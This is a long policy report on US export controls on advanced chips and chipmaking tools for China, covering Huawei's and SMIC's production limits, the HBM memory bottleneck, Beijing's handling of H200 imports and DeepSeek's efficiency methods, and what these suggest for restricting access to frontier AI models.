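# What Chip Export Controls on China Suggest About Restricting Access to Frontier AI Models

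## What has been restricted: chips, chipmaking tools and models

Governments use export controls to limit what firms may sell or send abroad, usually by requiring a licence. The United States has long applied them to weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. Since 2018, and especially since October 2022, it has also applied them to the advanced chips that artificial intelligence (AI) needs and the machines that make those chips. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Japan and the Netherlands, the other two countries that make the most advanced chipmaking machines, have adopted similar rules.

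Chinese firms responded to the chip controls by making chips at home, getting more out of the computing power they had, smuggling chips, renting them abroad and publishing their models for anyone to download. In 2026 the US government went further and restricted the use of certain frontier AI models, the most capable at the time. The response to the chip controls is the nearest precedent for what people do when they cannot get such models.

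### From machine to model

Chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC make the processors that chatbots run on. They rely on chipmaking tools, above all lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines. These machines cost more than $100 million each, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

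Thousands of finished chips, wired together in a data centre, supply computing power, which AI developers can own or rent over the internet. They use it for training, the long calculation that produces a model's weights, which are the numbers the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Most frontier developers keep their weights private and sell hosted access, in which the user sends a question and the developer's computers run the model and return the answer. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, after which they cannot monitor how the models are used or withdraw them.

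| Link in the chain | What it lets its holder do | Controls that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Make chips for years | Dutch block on EUV sales after US pressure from 2018; US rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| AI chips and memory | Train and run models | US rules of 2022 and 2023; memory rule of 2024; H20 and H200 decisions of 2025 and 2026 |
| Rented computing power | Train and run models while the contract lasts | US remote-access rule of November 2026 |
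| Model weights | Run, copy and alter a model anywhere | AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced |
| Hosted access | Put questions to a model within its developer's limits | Companies' country rules, staged release, government orders |

Where in the supply chain a control applies affects how quickly it takes effect and how easily people can get round it. A factory that cannot buy an EUV machine has no other supplier, but its output suffers only over years. A user cut off from a hosted model loses access at once, and may have another model running the same afternoon. Customs officers can at least count chips, but weights are a file, and a single stolen copy is enough to defeat a control on them.

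Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that any single point of control will fail. It proposes combining limits on training compute, model queries and cloud access, since an adversary would find it much harder to get round all of them at once. This would work only if allied governments acted together, because people tend to exploit gaps between countries' rules.

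### The chip controls since 2018

In 2018 the US government began urging the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which is partly state-owned. The Dutch government blocked the sale. According to AI Frontiers, China would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. Also in 2018, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, the legal basis for nearly all the restrictions described below. It lets BIS change its rules without prior notice or public comment.

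On 7 October 2022 BIS moved from blocking particular sales to a general regime covering both chips and chipmaking. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced that sellers would need a licence to send China high-performance chips, computers containing them, or items bound for a Chinese supercomputer. They would also need one to supply any factory in China that made processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, or memory chips beyond set limits. For Chinese-owned factories BIS adopted a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. It judged applications for foreign-owned factories one by one. Americans needed a licence to give any of these factories help. BIS also claimed authority over certain chips made abroad with American technology, so its rules can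 bind a factory in Taiwan.

The 2022 rule limited the performance of individual chips, so a buyer could get the same computing power by combining a larger number of smaller chips, each under the limit. To prevent this, BIS added a limit in October 2023 on "performance density", roughly a chip's performance divided by its area, according to the law firm Orrick's *U.S. Expands China-Related Export Controls Regarding Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The new limit catches small chips from advanced factories, which have low total performance but high performance per square millimetre.

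BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) also covers purchases through affiliated companies. From then on, sellers needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself was located. For chips just below the limits, sellers had to notify BIS, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

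Memory came next, on 2 December 2024, when BIS put HBM under control along with 24 types of chipmaking tool and 3 types of software. It also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, the register of firms that Americans may not freely supply. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gives two aims: to slow China's development of AI with military uses, and to impair its effort to build its own chip industry. A shortage of memory serves both aims, because a Chinese factory that makes a good processor still needs HBM to go with it.

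Each round of controls until then had tightened the last, but over the next year policy went back and forth. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) reports that Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate AI, had developed the H20 specifically to comply with the earlier limits. Verdict reported that the government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. In August the government granted licences, and officials expected 15 per cent of the revenue in return, though no regulation requiring this had been published. According to a company filing quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under those licences.

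On 8 December 2025, according to JD Supra, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of a stronger chip, Nvidia's H200, and a comparable AMD chip, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented this on 15 January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 15,800, below the ceiling of 21,000.

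The rule sets strict conditions. Exports to China of any one product may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Oddly, BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a firm in Shanghai might be allowed to buy a chip that its own subsidiary in Singapore would probably be refused. Roy (2026) notes in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that even before BIS published the rule, David Sacks, a White House adviser, was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200.

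On 31 May 2026 BIS tightened controls again, this time on Chinese firms operating abroad. Its guidance said that sellers need a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies wherever they are (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). BIS had imposed that requirement in 2023, but a half-finished change of policy (the AI Diffusion Rule, below) had left exporters unsure what still applied. BIS (2026) let data centres already in operation keep using their chips until further notice.

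Chinese companies could still pay a data centre abroad, in Malaysia for example, to use its Nvidia chips, because the rules on physical exports did not cover remote use. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for chips when the seller knows that they will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

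### Four ways to gate a model

Gating means limiting who may use a model, by nationality, location, identity check or approved list, while its developer keeps the weights. The oldest form is a country rule that a company adopts voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, leave China off the list of countries they serve. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve. BIS had taken the same step for chips two years earlier, for much the same reason.

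In a staged release, a developer gives a model to approved users first and widens access later. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, an early large language model. It began admitting applicants from a waiting list in June 2020 and dropped the list in November 2021. A government can also decide who gets access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department authorised the release of restricted models to specific trusted partners, according to a legal update that *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites.

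Government controls on weights differ from gating in the strict sense because they restrict where the model itself may go. The one American attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It combined a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips with a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose weights are not published. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. Under such a rule, a developer would need permission to install its model in a data centre in the Gulf, for example. The rule did not cover people there sending questions to a model running in Virginia, because they would not receive the weights.

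BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. This made sense, because withholding a model protects nothing when anyone can download a better one for free. But it also meant that the control's reach depended on which models other developers, including Chinese ones, chose to publish.

Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) noted that exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. They never had to, because the Trump administration announced that May, amid protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule. The rule of November 2026 formally removed it, including its weights control. There is therefore no record of how a weights control works in practice, and any judgement about one has to rely on the experience with chips.

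Lastly, a government can give a developer a direct order. American law lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence for some activity, if officials find a possible link to weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and tools to particular Chinese buyers. The same power was the most likely basis for the order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. A letter works within days and needs no published rule. But outsiders cannot see what it requires or why, so neither customers nor other developers can tell what would get it lifted.

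### Two questions, and the comparison both need

People get around a restriction through substitution or leakage. Substitution means replacing the restricted good with another good, supplier or method, such as combining many small chips in place of a few large ones. Leakage means the restricted party still gets the good, through smuggling, resale or rental. AI Frontiers reports that, until 2024, a shell company working with Huawei, the Chinese technology firm, illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Better enforcement can stop leakage, but a substitute, once built, stays on the market even if the restriction ends.

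Diffusion is the spread of a given level of AI capability to more actors over time. One such level is the ability to break into a simulated company network unaided, in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about twenty hours. This ability had spread to an open-weight model by July 2026, when British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, completed the exercise in one attempt out of ten. The strongest closed models were still more reliable, succeeding six or seven times in ten, Woodward and Rogoyski report.

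Gating raises two separate questions. The delay question is whether gating slows rivals, such as Chinese AI companies, in reaching a given level of capability. The safeguards question is whether gating increases the use of models without effective safeguards. Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Gating can help in one respect and do harm in the other. It might delay a rival laboratory by some months while sending thousands of ordinary users to a model that nobody monitors. It might also have no effect on either the laboratory or the users.

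Chip controls are a good guide to how much restricting models might delay China. They are a poor guide to the effect on safeguards, because Chinese chips are slower than American ones but no easier to misuse, whereas the choice of model supplier can matter a great deal. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent for espionage against about thirty organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign because the group was using the company's hosted service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer could have noticed.

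Neither question can be answered without considering what would have happened without the controls. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has long complained that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives to American chips, as Fortune (2025) reports, and Chinese chipmaking has grown since 2022. But FDD (2025), a brief defending the controls, points out that Beijing has invested heavily in the industry since 2014, so some of that growth would have come anyway. AI Frontiers argues that with EUV machines, SMIC could by now have been second only to TSMC in advanced chips. If so, the controls could also be holding Chinese output far below where it would have been, even if it rises every year.

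The same calculation applies to models. Suppose a hundred foreign companies lose access to a gated model, and a year later forty of them use an open-weight one. If thirty of the forty would have switched anyway, because the open model was cheaper or let them keep their data in-house, gating caused only ten of the switches. The safeguards question concerns only those of the ten whose new model lacks effective safeguards.

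The effects of chip controls are hard to isolate because there is no unrestricted China to compare against, and Washington changed the rules on tools, chips and memory in overlapping rounds while loosening some of them. Restrictions on models are somewhat easier to study because a developer can cut off some customers on a known date and leave others alone, and anyone with usage data can then see what each group did next.

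## Making the restricted chips at home

The most direct response to an export ban is to make the banned good at home. For AI chips this takes five kinds of work: designing the processor, printing it on silicon, making the fast memory that feeds it, joining the two in one package, and writing the software that lets developers use the result. Chinese firms now do all five, but not equally well, and the weakest step, which in 2026 is memory, limits how many finished chips they can make.

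### Designing and printing the processor

The controls hinder chip design least. Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu all design AI processors. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs* cites Morgan Stanley data in which the newest Huawei and Cambricon chips produce text 50 to 150 per cent faster than Nvidia's H20. But Nvidia built the H20 to fit under the American limits, so it is an easy chip to beat. The research group Epoch AI compares Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, with the B300, which Nvidia sells outside China. The Ascend performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second and the B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion, nearly seven times as many.

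Part of that gap comes from manufacturing. Without EUV machines, SMIC uses older ones that print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. These can't print the finest patterns in one pass, so SMIC splits each pattern into parts and prints them in separate passes. Each extra pass slows production and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million that TSMC fits into the same area on Nvidia's new Rubin processor. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead until 2030, because TSMC is also improving and China probably won't have its own EUV machines before then.

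SMIC also has to discard more of the chips it makes. Defects fall more or less at random on a wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts its chips, so a large die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuit) is more likely to have a defect than a small one. The share of good dies is about e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, 70 per cent of the dies for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip are good. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies would be.

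Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them from TSMC. Its 2026 chip, the 950, relies much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 mm² each. By the same formula, the smaller size would raise the share of good dies from about 18 to about 35 per cent. The switch to smaller dies probably explains why Huawei's published plans put the 950 below the 910C in processing power. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, took the drop as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling.

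Even so, SMIC can make enough dies for Huawei's present needs. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that SMIC's advanced lines could process 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to get millions of Ascend dies. It also had about 2.9 million dies from TSMC, obtained through the shell-company scheme. MERICS, in *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, is less confident about SMIC because every Chinese AI chip firm depends on its capacity. That capacity could fall short later, since Huawei will want more dies if memory becomes plentiful.

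### Memory sets the number of chips

A processor can only work as fast as data reaches it. High-bandwidth memory gets its speed from stacked memory dies and thousands of tiny connections to the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make it for Nvidia. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, began producing it in quantity only in 2026.

Until then, Huawei relied on stockpiled foreign memory. The memory rule of 2 December 2024 did not require full compliance until 31 December, and Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between. China bought 13 million stacks in total, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. At that ratio, Samsung's shipments that month were enough for about 860,000 chips, more than Huawei shipped in all of 2025.

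Chinese officials evidently knew that the shortage was in memory. Patel and colleagues report that in the 2025 trade talks, the officials asked Washington to relax the memory controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

Epoch AI built its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output by going through each source of memory in turn:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM |
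| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the ban or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Only 240,000 of these 1.5 million chips, about one in six, use HBM from Chinese factories. The smuggling figures are the least certain, because Epoch AI infers them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

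The largest row shows how Huawei worked around the shortage. A chatbot first reads the whole question, which takes a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, rereading the model's weights for each piece. Huawei designed the 950PR for the reading stage, where slow memory matters less, and saved the scarce HBM for the 950DT. Patel and colleagues had forecast in September 2025 that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They had considered slower memory but judged it unsuitable for leading models. Their forecast holds for chips with HBM, of which Epoch AI counts 750,000, but Huawei doubled the total by designing a separate chip for the reading stage.

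The foreign stockpile runs out in 2026. Using Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI estimates, Huawei's output would still be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. Two gaps multiply to give that result:

computing output gap = (gap in usable HBM) × (gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM)

In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories can give Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028 the expansion of the Chinese memory maker CXMT cuts Nvidia's lead in memory to 11 times, but Nvidia's newer processors raise its lead in computing power per gigabyte to 9 times, so its total is still about 100 times Huawei's. Memory limits Huawei now, but as memory becomes easier to get, Huawei will be increasingly limited by the quality of its processors,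 which depends on lithography.

### Packaging and software

China is strong in packaging, the work of joining dies and memory into one device. Foreign chip companies have outsourced this work to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades. Huawei relies heavily on packaging to improve its chips. It plans for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the Ascend 950, but SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent. Nearly all the rest of the improvement has to come from putting larger dies, or more of them, into each package.

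After that, Huawei wants to stack processor dies vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030. The export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond dies together, and Chinese firms are buying them. Besi, the leading maker of one important type, got about 27 per cent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent by the fourth quarter. But Nvidia also plans to stack dies, in 2028 and on a much finer process.

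Software is harder to buy. Developers write AI programs for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia has been developing for some twenty years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, full of bugs and badly documented. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek still could not complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia's chips.

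Weaker chips are more workable for running a finished model than for training one, and Chinese developers divide their purchases accordingly. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to answer users' questions and has no plans to train on them. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, which may be why the installation schedule depends on Huawei's production.

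Export controls could help close the software gap. Much of CUDA's quality came from demanding customers finding faults that Nvidia then fixed. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips now find faults in Huawei's software in the same way. According to The Next Web, DeepSeek spent months rewriting its core code for CANN. Epoch AI thinks this process could make Ascend chips work better in practice than their specifications suggest, but that it is still at an early stage.

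### Why controls on tools and memory bind harder

A ban on finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers, because companies that would have preferred Nvidia have to buy elsewhere, and Huawei and Cambricon no longer have to beat the best American chip to win an order. Controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit those makers' ability to fill the orders. If the United States had banned only the chips, Huawei would have had a protected market and could still have equipped its factories with the best machines in the world.

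Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every advanced die China could print. With Chinese HBM alone, they expected about 300,000. These estimates come from a model of the supply chain, and the larger one is a ceiling because it assumes SMIC would give all its advanced capacity to Ascend. Still, a chip ban without a memory control would have restrained Huawei far less.

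The controls on tools and memory also have gaps. One was the month in which Samsung emptied its warehouses. Another, according to Patel and colleagues, is that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt matching rules six months late or never, and Chinese factories use the delay to order years' worth of machines.

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues the opposite, that the tool controls helped Chinese toolmakers just as the chip ban helped Huawei. Chinese firms held 10 to 15 per cent of the country's market for chipmaking machines before the controls tightened. Their share rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and is now 40 per cent for both etching and thin-film deposition machines. Chinese scientists have also reportedly built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen from parts of old ASML machines.

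These gains are large, but CSIS thinks most of them probably come from machines for older generations of chips. A prototype is also a long way from a machine that can print thousands of wafers a week. The effect CSIS describes is likely to matter most in the 2030s. Until then, the missing machines keep SMIC at roughly the 7- to 5-nanometre generation.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

To add up chips of different strengths, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the number of low-precision operations a chip performs each second by the number Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, performs. Huawei's best chip counts as about half an H100.

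| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100e per chip, on average | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with less than a sixth of the power, so its total computing power is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The share is at most 6 per cent within Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The measure probably favours Huawei, because it ignores software, and poor software leaves more of a chip's capacity idle. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The performance gap can widen even if that lag stays the same, and Nvidia's best chip goes from about 7 times as powerful as Huawei's now to about 17.5 times in 2027.

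McGuire's forecast, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, was close to this. In his cautious case, Huawei would make 1 million AI chips in 2026 and have under 3 per cent of Nvidia's computing output. In his aggressive case, it would make 2 million chips that year and have 4 per cent, down from 5 per cent in 2025 and falling to 2 per cent in 2027. For 2025 he assumed at most 800,000 chips, double the highest public estimates he accepted, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. He was therefore too cautious about Huawei's production but roughly right about its share, because Nvidia grew as well. Both his figures and Epoch AI's are estimates, since Huawei does not publish its output.

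Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images of the buildings and cooling equipment at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to estimate roughly how much power the machines inside can use. Huawei began clearing land in October 2023 and had the first building running by June 2025, with about 19,000 H100e. Two more buildings brought the total to about 81,000 H100e by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts this at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028, which would still be only about 12 per cent of Colossus 2's current capacity.

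The site also depends on foreign parts. It runs on Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, and engineers who took apart a 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. So a Chinese data centre full of Chinese-branded chips can still get a good part of its capacity from leakage. Another building, which Epoch AI expects to open in early 2028 with Ascend 950DTs, will depend much more on what SMIC and CXMT can make.

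### A large share of a small supply

News reports often measure China's progress by the share of its domestic market that Chinese chips hold, which has risen fast but is easy to misread.

Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) reports figures from the research firm IDC showing that buyers in China received about 4 million AI cards in 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million of them, or 55 per cent. Chinese firms shipped 1.65 million, or 41 per cent, about half of them from Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. If foreign firms had shipped nothing and Chinese firms had shipped as many cards as they did, the Chinese share would have risen from 41 to 100 per cent without Chinese factories making any more chips. The number of cards reaching Chinese buyers would have fallen by almost 60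 per cent.

Something like this is happening in 2026, except that Chinese output is growing. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese firms will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips this year, 136 per cent more than in 2025 but still only about 13 per cent of the world's high-end chips. That share overstates China's position because it counts an Ascend chip the same as a much stronger Nvidia chip.

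The Chinese share is even lower when measured by computing power. If Huawei accounts for about 60 per cent of Chinese production, all Chinese makers together would produce around 1.5 million H100e in 2026, or 6 to 7 per cent of Nvidia's output. This comparison leaves out the AI chips that Google, AMD and other American firms design.

The forecasts of market share for 2026 seem to contradict one another, mostly because they count different things:

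- TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) put the Chinese share at 50 per cent. It came out the day after President Trump said that he would allow H200 sales, when it looked as though large numbers of them would soon reach China.
- TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) raised the figure to nearly 90 per cent eight months later. By then H200 deliveries looked highly uncertain, and the new figure covers only high-end chips.
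- Morgan Stanley's 62 per cent, which The Next Web reports, is for Huawei alone and seems to be a share of what Chinese suppliers sell, with foreign chips left out. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. Morgan Stanley expects about $21 billion for all Chinese suppliers, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, which makes Huawei's part 57 per cent.
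- Morgan Stanley's other figure, 86 per cent for all Chinese suppliers, is a forecast for 2030.

Analysts disagree even about Nvidia's past share of the Chinese market. According to TrendForce, the investment bank Bernstein puts it at about 40 per cent in 2025 and expects 8 per cent in 2026. IDC, which counts cards, puts the 2025 share at 55 per cent. A difference of ten or fifteen points between two forecasts may therefore mean nothing. All of them show Nvidia's share falling, but none measures how much computing power China has.

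### Beijing's refusal of the H200

Chinese customers buy domestic chips partly because Nvidia's are scarce and partly because the Chinese government took steps to keep them from returning to Nvidia once Washington allowed it. MERICS reports that the government offers energy subsidies to data centres that use domestic chips, which draw more power for the same work, so that customers do not bear the full cost of the worse product. According to CSIS, officials told telecom operators in 2024 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. In 2025 they told AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns.

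The H200 was a harder test, because it has more than six times the H20's processing power and Chinese firms make nothing as good for training. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not sold any by mid-May 2026. This was partly because the two governments had set incompatible conditions. According to Tom's Hardware, American rules required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

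McGuire had already offered one explanation when Beijing turned down the H20. He argued that Chinese firms were so short of computing power that any American chip would help them, so refusing made sense only as a way to get Washington to offer something better. He thought it possible, but much less likely, that officials had underestimated the shortage. Events up to December 2025 fit his explanation well, since Trump offered the H200 a few months after Beijing refused the H20.

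Brookings sees China pursuing a policy of self-reliance, as it did in the early 2000s. China then kept Visa and MasterCard out of domestic payments and accepted years of worse service while its own network, UnionPay, caught up. Officials may be making the same trade with chips, accepting somewhat weaker AI models now for a strong chip industry later. They had also seen Washington reverse itself twice on the H20, so a company that built its systems around the H200 could not be sure of buying more.

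Events after mid-May favour the self-reliance reading. If Beijing had been holding out for a better offer, it would probably have pressed for one, but the American trade representative said that chip controls were not a major topic when Trump and Xi met that month. Beijing then began to admit H200s in small numbers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent.

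AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that officials said companies could get limited quantities of foreign chips for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese processors for running models. This policy lets in foreign chips where Chinese ones are weakest and reserves the rest of the market for Huawei and its rivals. The request for HBM in the trade talks fits the same pattern, because China's chip industry uses imported memory but competes with imported processors.

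The policy keeps a lot of computing power out of mainland China. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the stockpile has roughly two-thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026.

Brookings is less convincing when it argues that Chinese companies no longer need American chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That is well over the $21 billion Morgan Stanley expects all Chinese suppliers to earn from AI chips this year. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of 60 Chinese executives in which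 many were evaluating Hygon and Cambricon chips, but that does not commit them to buying any.

So the switch to Chinese chips has lasted mainly because the state insists on it, while the largest customers would still buy Nvidia if they could. They may get used to Chinese chips in time. Every program that DeepSeek rewrites for Huawei's software makes a return to Nvidia less necessary, and Nvidia has little reason to expect one. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the three months to 25 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that it then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

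## Efficiency gains and open release under scarcity

Chinese developers also responded by getting more out of each chip. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund. In December 2024 it released V3, which it had trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. In January 2025 it released R1, which reasons at length before it answers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) notes that R1 shares V3's architecture and that DeepSeek ran both models on H800s.

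Nvidia made the H800 to comply with American export rules. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that it closely resembles the H100, but the links between chips in the same server carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Zhao and most of the other authors work at DeepSeek, so the paper is the company's own account of how it coped with the restricted chip.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The figure covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments.

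### How DeepSeek saved computing power

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a "dense" model, every weight helps process every token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network consists of small blocks called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them, so V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights.

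DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory the numbers need and in theory doubles the speed, but it adds rounding errors. One very large number can cause smaller numbers scaled with it to round to zero, so DeepSeek scaled numbers in groups of 128 to limit this to one group. The H800 also kept too few digits when adding long lists of numbers, which caused errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 additions. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit version.

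V3 was also designed to use less memory. As a model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token in the chip's fast memory and reads it to produce each new one. V3 compresses this record to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the record takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of fast memory.

DeepSeek adapted its training methods to the slow links. A mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many chips, which have to exchange data at every layer. In V3's case, this took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek wrote a scheduler, DualPipe, that lets a chip calculate on one batch of data while it sends another. It also limited each token to experts in at most four servers, to reduce traffic over the even slower network between servers. And it avoided a common way of splitting single calculations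 across chips, because that relies on fast links. These workarounds used up to 20 of each chip's processing units to move data.

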